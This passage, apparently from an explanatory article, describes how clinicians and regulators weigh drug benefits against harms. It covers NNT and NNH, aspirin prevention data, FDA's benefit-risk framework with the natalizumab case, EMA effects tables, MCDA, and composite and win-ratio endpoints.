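Both numbers also describe net differences between groups. Three fewer strokes per hundred patients could mean that the drug prevented three strokes, or that it prevented five and caused two. The numbers do not show whether the patients who avoided a stroke were the same ones who bled. Determining that requires an endpoint that covers each patient's overall outcome.

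### Why the balance depends on baseline risk

The NNT depends on a patient's baseline risk, which is the chance of the disease outcome without treatment. Cook and Sackett (1995), in *The number needed to treat*, compared two groups of patients in trials of blood pressure drugs. Treatment reduced the five-year risk of stroke by 40% in both groups. Among patients with moderately high blood pressure, the risk fell from 20% to 12%, an NNT of 13. Among those with mildly high blood pressure, it fell from 1.5% to 0.9%, an NNT of 167.

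If a patient's baseline risk is f times that of the typical trial patient, and the relative benefit is the same, doctors can find the patient's NNT by dividing the trial's NNT by f. Someone with half the risk of the moderate group would have an NNT of 25.

Harm may not change with baseline risk in the same way. Suppose that the invented drug always prevents 30% of strokes and always causes ten extra bleeds per 1,000 people:

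| Five-year stroke risk without the drug | Strokes prevented per 1,000 | Extra bleeds per 1,000 | NNT | NNH divided by NNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 | 10 | 167 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 15 | 10 | 67 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 30 | 10 | 33 | 3 |
| 20% | 60 | 10 | 17 | 6 |

If a bleed is as bad as a stroke, the drug does more harm than good at a stroke risk of 2% and clearly more good than harm at 20%. The break-even point is

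baseline risk = w × absolute increase in harm / relative reduction in the disease outcome

where w is how bad one bleed is compared with one stroke. When w is 1, this gives 0.01/0.30, or 3.3%. When w is one half, the break-even risk falls to 1.7%, and the drug would suit even the patients in the first row. A trial that enrolled mostly high-risk patients can therefore give an accurate NNT that is badly wrong for the healthier people who take the drug later.

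### Confidence intervals that pass through infinity

The invented trial would need to be fairly large to establish the drug's benefit. With only about 370 patients in each arm, the same stroke rates would give a risk difference of 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 7-point gain to a 1-point loss. The reciprocals of these limits are an NNT of 14 and an NNH of 100. Written as a single NNT interval, "14 to −100" makes little sense, and it doesn't seem to include the trial's own estimate of 33.

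Altman (1998), in *Confidence intervals for the number needed to treat*, explained that the problem lies in the scale. As the benefit shrinks from 7 percentage points to 1 and then to 0.1, the NNT rises from 14 to 100 and then to 1,000. At zero benefit the NNT is infinite, because no number of treated patients would produce one extra benefit. If the drug does harm, the NNH falls from infinity to 100 as the loss grows from zero to 1 point. The interval therefore runs from an NNT of 14 up through infinity and down to an NNH of 100, a range that includes the NNT of 33.

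Altman recommended reporting the whole confidence interval, with infinity in the middle. Some researchers had reported only half of it. For example, a comparison of the nausea drugs ondansetron and droperidol gave ondansetron an NNT of −12.5, with an interval from −3.7 to infinity. The reported interval suggested that ondansetron was at best no worse than droperidol. The full interval continued past infinity to an NNT of 9.1 in ondansetron's favour, so the trial did not establish which drug was better.

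Newcombe (1999), in *Confidence intervals for the number needed to treat*, replied that people are less likely to misunderstand the absolute risk reduction than the NNT. The absolute risk reduction is also easier to calculate with. If half of a drug's patients have an NNT of 20 and the other half an NNT of 200, their risk reductions are 5% and 0.5%. These average 2.75%, so the NNT for the whole group is 36, not 110, the average of the two NNTs. *Calculation of NNTs in RCTs with time-to-event outcomes* accepts such mathematical objections but considers them less important when doctors use the NNT only to explain results to patients. Analysts can do the calculations with risk differences and convert the answer to an NNT at the end.

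### Aspirin for preventing a first heart attack or stroke

Aspirin makes platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot, less sticky. This prevents some heart attacks and strokes and causes some bleeds. Doctors recommend a low dose for people who have already had a heart attack or stroke, because their risk of another is high. For people who have had neither, the benefits and harms are much more closely balanced.

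*Association of Aspirin Use for Primary Prevention With Cardiovascular Events and Bleeding* (Zheng and Roddick, 2019) combined 13 trials with 164,225 participants and a median follow-up of five years.

| Outcome | Change in risk with aspirin | NNT or NNH |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke | 0.41 points lower | NNT 241 |
| Heart attack | 0.28 points lower | NNT 361 |
| Ischaemic stroke | 0.19 points lower | NNT 540 |
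| Any major bleeding | 0.47 points higher | NNH 210 |
| Major stomach or bowel bleeding | 0.30 points higher | NNH 334 |
| Bleeding inside the skull | 0.11 points higher | NNH 927 |

Among 10,000 people, aspirin would prevent about 41 cardiovascular events and cause about 47 major bleeds. The ratio of NNH to NNT is 0.87, so aspirin does more good than harm only if a major bleed is somewhat less bad than a cardiovascular event. Aspirin did not significantly reduce deaths.

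The three-digit figures suggest more precision than the evidence supports. The confidence intervals run from about 170 to 435 for the NNT and from about 160 to 295 for the NNH. I.M. Matters (2019) reported the NNT as 265, the figure in the article's first version. *Aspirin for Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Events*, an earlier analysis of 14 trials, found an NNT of 284 and an NNH of 299 over an average of 6.8 years, which puts the ratio just above 1. All these results are compatible with benefit and harm being about equally frequent.

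Cook and Sackett's shortcut gives an NNT of about 120 for a person with twice the average cardiovascular risk. The ratio of NNH to NNT would rise to 1.7 if that person's bleeding risk stayed average, but cardiovascular and bleeding risks tend to rise together. In trials of people with a ten-year cardiovascular risk of at least 10%, aspirin prevented more events (0.63 percentage points) but also caused more bleeds (0.64 percentage points). For people with diabetes, the NNT was 153 and the NNH was 121.

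Age is one reason for this. Aspirin raises the risk of bleeding by about the same proportion at any age, but older people bleed more often to begin with, so it causes more bleeds among them, according to the US Preventive Services Task Force's *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* (2022). The task force, an independent panel of experts, advises people aged 60 or over not to start aspirin to prevent a first cardiovascular event. For those aged 40 to 59 with a ten-year cardiovascular risk of at least 10%, it finds a small net benefit and leaves the decision to patients and their doctors. In 2016 it recommended aspirin for people in their fifties at that level of risk if they had no raised risk of bleeding and were likely to live long enough to benefit.

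The American College of Cardiology published its own advice in June 2026. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, the college reserves preventive aspirin for people aged 40 to 70 with a very high cardiovascular risk and a low risk of bleeding. According to epocrates, it advises that everyone over 70 should generally avoid preventive aspirin. The college and the task force therefore differ about people in their sixties. Disagreement about this group is to be expected, because in the task force's model the effect of starting aspirin at that age ranged from a slight loss to a slight gain in healthy life expectancy, depending on cardiovascular risk.

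Deciding when to stop aspirin is separate from deciding whether to start it. A person who qualified for aspirin at 50 usually has a higher cardiovascular risk at 65 than someone who first qualifies at 65, so the first person may gain more from continuing than the second would from starting. The task force suggests considering stopping at around age 75.

The share of American adults aged 40 or over taking preventive aspirin fell from 7.4% in 2018 to 3.2% by the end of 2025, according to an Epic Research analysis of primary care records reported in Quotidiano di Ragusa's *Aspirina per il cuore* (2026).

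### Time and unlike outcomes

An NNT means little without a length of time. If 90% of untreated patients remain free of stroke for five years and a drug has a hazard ratio of 0.7, then 92.9% of treated patients (0.90^0.7) remain free of stroke, and the NNT is 35. Over one year, with a constant stroke rate, the NNT for the same drug would be 161. Comparing an NNT from a five-year trial with an NNH from a one-year trial would therefore make almost any drug with lasting risks look better than it is.

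Researchers also miscalculate the NNT when patients join a trial at different times and so have different lengths of follow-up. *The Number Needed to Treat* (Suissa, 2015) examines a trial of a blood pressure drug in 3,845 very elderly patients. The trial report gave an NNT of 94 to prevent one stroke over two years, but the correct calculation gives 63. Suissa also criticises meta-analyses that give a single NNT for trials of different lengths, a criticism that applies to the aspirin figures.

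*Calculating the number needed to treat* (Altman and Andersen, 1999) shows how to calculate an NNT when the outcome is the time until an event. HealthKnowledge's *Numbers needed to treat (NNTs)* recommends stating the control treatment, dose, duration, outcome and observation period with every NNT. But an NNT for a single time doesn't show when the benefits and harms occur. Bleeding from aspirin increases soon after people start taking it, whereas the benefit builds up over years, so a short trial would make aspirin look worse than a long one would.

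The problem of comparing unlike outcomes is harder to fix. Zheng and Roddick warn that the similar sizes of aspirin's benefit and harm are hard to interpret because the outcomes differ in severity. In the NNT, a small heart attack counts the same as a fatal stroke, and in the NNH, a stomach bleed counts the same as a bleed in the brain. Aspirin prevents 0.87 cardiovascular events for each major bleed it causes, but nearly four for each bleed inside the skull. A stroke caused by bleeding can count towards both the NNT and the NNH, because most of the trials included such strokes in the cardiovascular outcome and could also record them as major bleeds.

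Listing each outcome separately, as in the aspirin table, at least keeps a single ratio from hiding these differences. The task force went further and used quality-adjusted life-years, which count a year in poor health as less than a year in good health. This puts a stomach bleed and a disabling stroke on one scale, but someone still has to decide how much worse each makes a year of life.

### How well patients and doctors understand the numbers

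Studies have not shown that the NNT is easy to understand, although it was meant to be. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population* describes research in which 80% of participants agreed that a medicine was beneficial whatever its NNT, and some of those who disagreed had misread the number. It advises against using the NNT with the public. *NNTs and NNHs* reports that doctors do no better with the NNT than with the absolute risk reduction.

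The NNT is hard to interpret, probably in part because a larger number means a smaller benefit. An NNT and an NNH also have different denominators, so a patient told "one in 33" and "one in 100" has to convert them before comparing them.

Relative risks are not a good replacement for the NNT. In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better*, researchers asked one group of general practitioners whether they would take a drug that halved their ten-year risk of cardiovascular death, and 68% agreed. Only 18% of another group agreed to take a drug that raised their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%. Both questions describe the same effect, with an NNT of 100. The result doesn't show which group judged the drug correctly, because "halve" makes the benefit seem large and "98% to 99%" can make it seem small.

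Absolute numbers don't guarantee understanding either. In *Randomized trial of dentists’ understanding*, dentists considered a hypothetical gum disease in which 4 in 100 untreated patients would lose several teeth. Treatment alone reduced that risk by 25%, and treatment with antibiotics reduced it by 50%, so they would spare one and two patients in every 100, respectively. Many dentists who saw the percentages thought that 25 and 50 patients would be spared. Slightly more dentists understood the benefit when they saw absolute numbers, but most in both groups got it wrong because they ignored how few patients would lose teeth without treatment.

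The review of communication strategies found that people compare risks more easily when the denominators are the same. A doctor could tell a patient that, of 1,000 similar people, 100 would have a stroke within five years without the invented stroke drug and 70 with it, while 20 would have a major bleed without it and 30 with it. This shows the patient the baseline risks, which an NNT of 33 and an NNH of 100 leave out.

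## How regulators weigh benefit against risk

A regulator has to make one decision for everyone who might take a drug, whereas a doctor can explain the likely benefits and harms and leave the choice to the patient. In its 2023 guidance, FDA acknowledges that its decision can conflict with an individual patient's. The agency may refuse a drug that some patients would accept despite its dangers, if most would gain little and nobody can predict who would gain more.

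### Natalizumab

In multiple sclerosis, white blood cells enter the brain and damage the insulation around nerve fibres. Patients have relapses, in which they may lose their sight or the use of a leg for weeks, and many become permanently disabled. Natalizumab (Tysabri), an antibody given as a monthly infusion, keeps white blood cells from leaving the bloodstream. The FDA approved it in November 2004 on about a year of data from two trials that were still running. In one, it had reduced relapses by about two-thirds compared with placebo.

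Three months later its makers, Biogen Idec and Elan, took it off the market because two trial patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), an often fatal brain infection. Many adults carry the virus that causes PML without harm because white blood cells keep it in check, so the harm probably came from the same mechanism as the benefit. A third case was then found in a trial for Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder, in a patient whose death doctors had blamed on a brain tumour.

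Yousry and colleagues (2006) looked for further cases among 3,116 people who had taken the drug in trials and found none. They estimated the risk at 1 in 1,000 over an average of 18 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000. Polman and colleagues (2006) reported the full two-year results, in which disability worsened in 17% of patients on natalizumab and 29% of those on placebo.

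In March 2006, FDA asked an advisory committee whether natalizumab should return to the market. According to FDA's *Structured Approach to Benefit-Risk Assessment in Drug Regulatory Decision-Making* (2013), patients and their families described the difference the drug had made and said they would accept the risk of PML. The committee voted unanimously for its return, and FDA agreed that June. The agency judged natalizumab more effective than the alternatives, although no trial had compared them directly.

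The drug returned to the market under a restricted programme called TOUCH. Only registered doctors, pharmacies and infusion centres may handle it, and each patient must enrol and acknowledge the risk. Before every infusion, a nurse asks about new neurological symptoms. These questions cannot prevent PML, but they can help doctors catch it early and stop treatment.

With longer use, PML became more common. Bloomgren and colleagues (2012) counted 212 cases among 99,571 patients, or 2.1 per 1,000. By then, a blood test could show who carried antibodies to the virus. The estimated risk was at most 0.09 per 1,000 in patients without antibodies. It was 11.1 per 1,000 in patients who had antibodies, had previously taken immunosuppressants, and were in their third or fourth year of treatment. A single decision about natalizumab's risk had covered groups whose risks differed more than a hundredfold.

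### FDA's Benefit-Risk Framework

FDA uses the natalizumab decision to illustrate how much depends on the disease and the other treatments for it. The agency began designing its Benefit-Risk Framework in 2009 by studying difficult past decisions and interviewing the reviewers involved. The resulting form has four rows and two columns, followed by an overall conclusion. FDA had no such form in 2006, but one for natalizumab might have looked like this:

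| | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of condition | Multiple sclerosis often causes lasting disability, at a pace that varies widely | The disease is serious enough to justify some serious risk |
| Current treatment options | Older drugs reduce relapses by about a third, and some patients relapse despite them | Patients need something more effective |
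| Benefit | Disability worsened in 17% of patients, against 29% on placebo; no direct comparison with other drugs | The benefit is large and matters to patients |
| Risk and risk management | Three cases of PML, about 1 per 1,000 in 18 months; risk of longer use unknown | Acceptable with informed patients, restricted distribution and monitoring |

The first two rows describe the patients' situation without the drug, so a reviewer could complete them before seeing any trial results. The benefit row covers the size of the effect, how long it lasts, and whether the endpoint matters to patients. The last row covers how severe, frequent and reversible the harms are, and what doctors can do about them. FDA originally had separate rows for risk and risk management, but it merged them in 2017 because the two are closely linked, according to FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment in Drug Regulatory Decision-Making*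 (2018).

The columns separate facts from judgements, so readers can see where reviewers disagree. For example, two reviewers may agree that a drug causes one brain infection per 1,000 patients but disagree about whether that risk is acceptable.

The framework does not score benefits and risks numerically. In its 2013 plan, FDA argued that numerical weights rest on judgements that are "at best debatable and at worst arbitrary", and that these judgements would be hard for outsiders to see in a complex model. It also argued that such models suit yes-or-no decisions, whereas its own decisions often come with conditions. For example, it could have refused natalizumab, approved it without restrictions or approved it with restrictions, and each set of restrictions would have produced a different balance of benefit and risk. FDA still wants reviewers to measure each benefit and risk as precisely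 as possible, but it objects to combining those measurements by formula.

### Healthy people and people without alternatives

The maker of RotaShield withdrew the vaccine in 1999, a year after its approval, because of a much smaller risk than natalizumab's. RotaShield protected infants against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. About one extra case of intussusception, a dangerous but usually treatable blockage of the bowel, occurred for every 10,000 infants vaccinated. The infants were healthy beforehand, and rotavirus killed only a few dozen American children a year.

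Under its stated general policy, FDA is less willing to accept serious risks from preventive medicines, which healthy people may take, and from drugs for conditions that already have safer treatments. It may accept more risk and more uncertainty when a disease is serious and patients have no good alternative. For rare diseases it may accept smaller trials, though the applicant must still supply substantial evidence that the drug works. The agency also counts it somewhat in a drug's favor if patients can feel the benefit. Someone whose pain doesn't improve can stop after a week, but someone taking a drug to prevent a stroke can't tell that it isn't helping.

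The same vaccine could justify a different decision in another country. If rotavirus killed one child in 250 there (an invented figure), a vaccine that prevented half of those deaths would save 20 lives for each extra bowel blockage. Rotavirus was then killing several hundred thousand children a year worldwide, mostly in poor countries, but the American withdrawal effectively ended the vaccine's use everywhere.

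### Risk management programmes

Since 2007, FDA has had the power to require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS) when a drug's benefits would not otherwise outweigh its risks. A REMS may require only a leaflet for patients, or it may control who can prescribe the drug and which tests patients need before taking it. Thalidomide is sold in the United States under a REMS. FDA approved it in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, on condition that women who could become pregnant use contraception and take regular pregnancy tests.

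Restrictions can also keep a drug from people who need it. Clozapine helps some patients with schizophrenia when other drugs have failed, but it can cause a dangerous fall in white blood cells. For years, pharmacies could not dispense it without a recent blood count on file. The FDA ended this requirement in 2025, partly to improve access, but kept the monitoring advice in the label.

### Opioids and harm to other people

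Opioid painkillers can kill people who were never prescribed them. If doctors gave 1,000 patients 60 tablets each after surgery and each patient took 40, 20,000 tablets would be left in patients' homes, where a teenager might take them, a visitor might steal them or a toddler might swallow one. In a trial, staff would count and collect the leftover tablets, and the safety table would include only the 1,000 patients. The trial could measure pain relief and constipation accurately but miss the most serious harm, which is to people who aren't patients in the trial.

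FDA therefore considers misuse, addiction, accidental exposure and overdose among patients and others when it assesses these drugs, and federal law recognises that it may. European law is similarly broad because it defines a medicine's risks to include risks to public health (Kouroumalis, 2019, *Benefit/risk assessment of medicinal products*).

One opioid has left the market because of this policy. Endo had reformulated Opana ER, a long-acting form of oxymorphone, to make the tablets harder to crush and snort. Some people injected it instead, and shared needles spread HIV and hepatitis C. In June 2017 FDA asked Endo to withdraw the drug, although it still relieved pain in patients who took it as prescribed. Regulators base such decisions on weaker evidence than a trial provides, since overdose records and surveys have no randomised control group. These decisions also take a treatment away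 from patients in pain to protect other people.

### The EMA's effects table

European assessors set out the main effects of a drug side by side in an effects table. EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project* (2014) gives an example for vandetanib, a drug for a rare thyroid cancer, based on the agency's published assessment. Its main figures are:

| Effect | Placebo | Vandetanib |
|---|---|---|
| Median time until the cancer grew or the patient died | 19.3 months | 30.5 months |
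| Tumour response | 13% | 45% |
| Severe diarrhoea | 2.0% | 10.8% |
| Severe QT-related heart events | 1.0% | 13.4% |
| Severe infection | 36.4% | 49.8% |

The full table also defines each effect and lists the doubts about it. Patients on vandetanib had not clearly lived longer, perhaps because it was too early to tell. Follow-up was short for a drug that patients would take for a long time, and nobody knew how many of the QT changes would lead to torsades de pointes. The table lists the responses alongside these doubts, including limiting the drug to patients with symptoms and aggressive disease and studying a lower dose.

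An effects table makes it hard to overlook a major harm, but it does not show how the assessors weighed 11 months without cancer growth against 12 more heart events per 100 patients.

### Multi-criteria decision analysis

Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a numerical method for weighing a drug's benefits against its risks. Assessors choose the effects that matter, convert each result to a score from 0 to 100, and give each effect a weight. They then multiply each score by its weight and add the products to get the drug's total.

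In this invented example, two drugs treat the same disease. Drug A works better, and drug B is safer.

| Effect | Scores 0 | Scores 100 | Drug A (score) | Drug B (score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relapse in two years | 20% | 70% | 60% (80) | 40% (40) | 60% |
| Serious infection | 10% | 0% | 6% (40) | 1% (90) | 30% |
| Nausea | 50% | 0% | 20% (60) | 10% (80) | 10% |

Drug A scores 0.6 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 66, and drug B scores 59. Suppose another assessor worries more about infections and raises their weight from 30% to 44%. Relapses and nausea keep their six-to-one ratio, with weights of 48% and 8%. Drug A now scores 60.8 and drug B 65.2, so the ranking reverses even though the trial results are the same.

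The two assessors can restate their disagreement in medical terms, as the number of relapses that one serious infection counts as. The first assessor gave 60 points of weight to a 50-point range in relapses (1.2 per percentage point) and 30 to a 10-point range in infections (3 per percentage point), so a serious infection counted as 2.5 relapses. With the second assessor's weights it counts as 4.6, and the two drugs score equally at about 3.7. A doctor who has treated both problems could judge how many relapses a serious infection should count as.

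A weight therefore makes sense only in relation to its scale. If the team extended the infection scale to 20% but left the weight at 30%, each infection would count half as much.

EMA's *Benefit-risk methodology project* (2012) describes tests of MCDA on five drugs then under review. Teams of four to six assessors each built a model in less than a working day. On all 20 items of a questionnaire, they rated the method higher on average than their usual process. These ratings show that assessors liked the method, not that it improved their decisions. The report recommends full models for difficult cases, where the balance could tip either way. It also describes a chart that shows how far each weight can move before the ranking changes, with red for less than 5 points, yellow for 5 to 15 and green for more than 15. In the example, the infection weight would be yellow, because the drugs tie when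 it reaches about 39%.

### Asking patients to choose

The weights could come from patients instead of assessors. The patients who testified for natalizumab were not a random sample, and people a drug has helped are more likely to travel to a hearing. In a choice experiment, researchers ask a larger and more representative group the same questions.

Researchers first interview patients to find out which features of a treatment matter to them. They then ask each participant to choose repeatedly between two hypothetical treatments. One might delay disability by five years and carry a 0.5% annual risk of a fatal infection, while the other delays it by three years with no such risk. From many such choices, a statistical model estimates how much each feature counts. In a common version,

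chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

where V is a treatment's total value to patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra year before disability adds 0.5 to V and each 0.1 percentage point of annual risk subtracts 0.4. Two extra years add 1.0, and a risk of 0.25% a year cancels that out. This is the maximum acceptable risk, the point at which a typical patient would be indifferent to the trade.

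Johnson and colleagues (2009) ran such an experiment with 651 people who had multiple sclerosis. They described a treatment that would reduce relapses from four to one and delay the worsening of disability from three years to five. In return, patients would accept a 0.38% annual risk of death or disability from PML. That is more than five times the risk estimated in 2006, about 0.07% a year, which supports the FDA's decision to let natalizumab return. But it is below the risk later found in the most vulnerable group, roughly 0.55% a year.

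The comparison is approximate, because natalizumab's benefits differ from those in the survey. Answering a survey is also different from accepting an infusion, and many people find small probabilities hard to grasp. An average can hide large disagreements. FDA's *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies*, a draft international guideline, recommends reporting how preferences vary, and notes that patients with severe disease may be more or less willing to take risks than others. It also warns against using doctors' preferences in place of patients'.

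FDA will consider a well-run study of patient preferences alongside the trial results, but such a study cannot make up for a lack of substantial evidence that the drug works.

### The dispute over numbers

Supporters of numerical methods argue that regulators use weights whether or not they write them down. Over two years, natalizumab prevented a worsening of disability in about 120 of every 1,000 patients and, at the risk estimated in 2006, caused PML in about 1.3. By allowing the drug back on the market, FDA implied that a case of PML was less than about 90 times as bad as a worsening of disability, assuming no other effects mattered. At the upper end of the confidence interval for PML risk, that limit was about 30 times. FDA never had to state or defend either number, so nobody could check whether it applied the same standard to the next drug.

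Critics reply that a total such as 66 against 59 looks like a measurement but is partly an opinion. Patients, doctors and companies may want different weights, and a company that chooses them after seeing the results can probably find a set that favours its drug. Adding up weighted scores can also count one harm twice if it appears under two names. No weight can account for an undiscovered harm, which was natalizumab's main problem in 2004.

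The critics are right that a model should not make the decision. But the weights behind a written judgement are just as debatable. Explicit weights, like the scores for choosing a cancer dose, let readers check how much the result depends on them. If drug A still scored better under every weight a reasonable person might choose, there would be no need to agree on the weights.

FDA's framework has made the agency's reasoning easier to follow, but there is less evidence that it has made decisions more consistent. An outside evaluation, summarised in FDA's 2018 plan, covered 43 applications and included interviews with 104 FDA staff, 45 company representatives and 154 others. On average, each group rated the completed frameworks between good and excellent for clarity. Three-quarters of the staff found the form useful for organising or recording their thinking, while the rest saw it mainly as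 a way to communicate with outsiders. At the time, FDA published frameworks only for approved drugs, so readers could not compare them with its rejections. It began releasing rejection letters more widely in 2025.

### What regulators have adopted

FDA has included the framework in its review documents since 2013 for products such as vaccines and since 2015 for most new drugs. In its 2023 guidance, the agency calls the final decision a "qualitative, subjective judgment" and considers a written assessment adequate in many cases. Companies may add a numerical analysis, preferably planned in advance, but FDA will not base its decision on the result alone.

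The EMA tested the effects table on nine products in early 2013, and by 2019 the table was part of the agency's standard assessment template. MCDA remains optional. In 2016, the International Council for Harmonisation revised its format for drug applications to specify how companies should present their benefit-risk assessments.

The council's members endorsed the draft guideline on patient preference studies, E22, in November 2025. FDA published it for comment in February 2026, the European consultation closed in April, and it was still a draft in June. *European groups weigh in on ICH E22 guideline on patient preference studies* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that European groups had asked how far a study from one region could apply in another. A major industry group also wanted the guideline to cover the views of caregivers, which the draft leaves out. In advanced dementia or diseases of infancy,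 caregivers may be the only people who can answer the survey.

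## Endpoints that combine benefit and harm in each patient

Effects tables, NNTs and weighted scores all use totals for each trial arm, which do not show whether a drug harmed the same patients it helped. Suppose treatments A and B each cure 50 of 100 patients and seriously harm 50, but A harms only the patients it cures and B harms only those it fails to cure.

| Patient's result | Treatment A | Treatment B |
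|---|---|---|
| Cured, not harmed | 0 | 50 |
| Cured and harmed | 50 | 0 |
| Neither | 50 | 0 |
| Harmed, not cured | 0 | 50 |

With separate endpoints, both treatments have efficacy and harm rates of 50%. Hamasaki (2024) describes another treatment with the same rates that leaves 25 patients in each row. In *A patient-centric paradigm and tool for clinical research*, Hamasaki, He and colleagues (2025) consider a case where the harm matters as much as the cure. They call a treatment like A worthless because every cure comes with an equal harm. They consider one like B good if doctors can find the right patients for it.

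If a cure scores plus one and a harm scores minus one, every patient on A scores zero. On B, half score plus one and half score minus one, so the average is also zero. B is better than A only if doctors can predict whom it will cure, and a patient who mainly wants to avoid the worst result might prefer A.

Separate rates of cure and harm give only a range for the share of patients cured without harm, and the width of that range depends on how common the harm is. If E is the share of patients cured and T the share harmed, the share cured without harm is between E − T (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of E and 1 − T. When both rates are 50%, it could be anything from 0% to 50%. When a drug cures 60% and harms 5%, it must be between 55% and 60%. Separate endpoints therefore lose the most information in diseases such as cancer and severe infections, where benefit and serious harm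 are both common.

### Composite endpoints

The simplest way to combine outcomes is a composite endpoint, which counts a patient as having an event if any of several outcomes occurs. Most composites combine outcomes of the disease, such as death, stroke and heart attack, but some also include harms from the drug. In the OCEANIC-AF trial, for example, one composite covered both strokes and bleeds. A composite produces more events than any of its components, so a smaller trial can detect a difference.

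A frequent, mild component can determine the result of a composite endpoint. In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 patients in each arm, 20 patients on placebo die and another 180 are hospitalized. On the drug, 30 die and another 120 are hospitalized. The number of patients with either event falls by a quarter, from 200 to 150, even though deaths rise by half.

A real trial of the cholesterol drug bempedoic acid had a milder form of this problem. Pocock, Gregson and colleagues point out in *The win ratio in cardiology trials* (2024) that the trial's clearly positive result came from fewer heart attacks and fewer procedures to reopen heart arteries. Cardiovascular deaths were slightly more common on the drug.

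Most trials also count only each patient's first event. EMPEROR-Preserved, a trial of empagliflozin in 5,988 people with heart failure, used a composite endpoint of cardiovascular death or a hospital stay for heart failure. This endpoint occurred in 415 patients on the drug and 511 on placebo. Counting only first events left out 148 cardiovascular deaths, about a third of the total, because those patients had already been counted for a hospital stay. It also left out 337 repeat hospital stays.

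Trial planners can keep efficacy and safety separate by making them co-primary endpoints, with equal standing. *Contemporary Chronic Limb-Threatening Ischemia Care in the United States* notes that this often requires more patients. This design prevents a gain on one endpoint from hiding a loss on the other, but still can't distinguish treatment A from treatment B.

### Net clinical benefit

Another approach is to give each outcome a weight. Singer and colleagues (2009) did this for warfarin in atrial fibrillation, where the drug prevents strokes caused by clots but can cause bleeding inside the skull. Their formula, with all rates per year, was

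net clinical benefit = (strokes and other clots without warfarin − those with it) − 1.5 × (bleeds inside the skull with warfarin − those without it)

The weight of 1.5 makes each bleed count as one and a half strokes. According to NEJM Clinician, the researchers applied the formula to 13,559 patients of a California health plan and found a net benefit of 0.68% a year, or about seven strokes avoided per 1,000 patients. The benefit depended on baseline risk, which doctors estimated with the CHADS2 score. The score gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and age of 75 or over, and two for a previous stroke or warning attack. *Benefit of warfarin in Afib* (Scheurer, 2009) reports no net benefit at scores of 0 or 1 and a benefit of 2.2% a year at scores of 4 to 6.

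These patients were not randomly assigned to warfarin, and according to *A net clinical benefit analysis of warfarin and aspirin on stroke*, their blood clotted too easily or not easily enough for 35% of their time on the drug. The paper's own analysis, of other patients, found 0.70 fewer strokes and 0.07 more bleeds inside the skull per 100 people per year. The net benefit was 0.63 when a bleed counted as one stroke, 0.59 when it counted as one and a half, and 0.56 when it counted as two.

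The choice of weight hardly matters here, because a bleed would have to be ten times as bad as a stroke to cancel the benefit. But the choice can reverse the result for preventive aspirin. Based on the figures given earlier, aspirin's net benefit is −0.06 percentage points if a major bleed is as bad as a cardiovascular event and +0.18 if it is half as bad.

Net clinical benefit puts different outcomes on one scale, but analysts calculate it from the event rates in each arm. Treatments A and B would therefore get the same score whatever weight the analysts chose.

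### Comparing patients in pairs

Analysts can compare patients' whole results instead of adding up events. They pair every patient in the treatment arm with every patient in the control arm and decide which patient in each pair did better. In a heart failure trial, they might first compare survival. If neither patient died, they compare the time to the first hospital stay, and if neither was hospitalized, the pair is tied.

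Patients join a trial at different times, so analysts compare each pair only over the time they followed both patients. If one patient left the trial healthy after 12 months and the other died in month 18, the death does not count in that comparison, because nobody knows whether the first patient was still alive then.

An invented trial has 100 patients in each arm and three possible results. The best is a cure without serious harm, the worst is death, and every other result is in the middle. On treatment, 60% of patients have the best result, 20% the middle one and 20% the worst. On control, the shares are 50%, 20% and 30%. Multiplying the shares gives the proportion of pairs in each combination:

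| | Control: best (50%) | Control: middle (20%) | Control: worst (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment: best (60%) | Tie, 30% | Win, 12% | Win, 18% |
| Treatment: middle (20%) | Loss, 10% | Tie, 4% | Win, 6% |
| Treatment: worst (20%) | Loss, 10% | Loss, 4% | Tie, 6% |

Out of 10,000 pairs, the treated patient does better in 3,600 (36%) and worse in 2,400 (24%), and the other 4,000 (40%) are ties.

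Finkelstein and Schoenfeld published a test for such comparisons in 1999. Each patient gets +1 for every other patient in the trial who did worse and −1 for every one who did better. Across both arms, 110 patients had the best result, 40 the middle one and 50 the worst, so a patient with the best result scores +90, one in the middle scores 50 − 110 = −60, and one who died scores −150. The treatment arm's total is

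60 × 90 − 20 × 60 − 20 × 150 = 1,200

This equals the number of wins minus the number of losses, because comparisons between two treated patients cancel out. If the treatment did nothing, chance would produce a total at least that far from zero about 10% of the time, so the result is not statistically significant. With 200 patients in each arm and the same percentages, that probability would be about 2%.

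The test shows whether the arms differ but not by how much. Statisticians have proposed several measures of the size of the difference, and the most common ones use the same three numbers:

win ratio = wins / losses = 36/24 = 1.5

net treatment benefit = wins − losses = 36% − 24% = 12 percentage points

DOOR probability = wins + half of ties = 36% + 20% = 56%

Stuart Pocock and colleagues published the win ratio in 2012. An earlier abstract, *The win ratio* (Wang, Ariti and colleagues, 2011), described pairing patients with similar risk where possible, but most trials now compare all possible pairs. Marc Buyse introduced net treatment benefit in 2010, under the name generalized pairwise comparisons. Scott Evans and colleagues introduced DOOR (desirability of outcome ranking) in 2015 for antibiotic trials. Net treatment benefit and the DOOR probability contain the same information in this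 example, because net treatment benefit is twice the DOOR probability, minus one.

The 36% win rate and 24% loss rate come from comparing different patients in pairs, so they don't measure the share of patients the treatment helped or hurt. The treatment would produce exactly these results if it saved 10 patients in every 100 from death and cured them, and made no difference to the other 90. The losses would then occur only because some treated patients were sicker than the control patients they were paired with. *Interpretational challenges of the Win Ratio in analyzing Hierarchical Composite Endpoints* (Du and Greene, 2025) finds that the meaning of these measures remains a concern even as more trials use them.

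### Hierarchies, scales and partial credit

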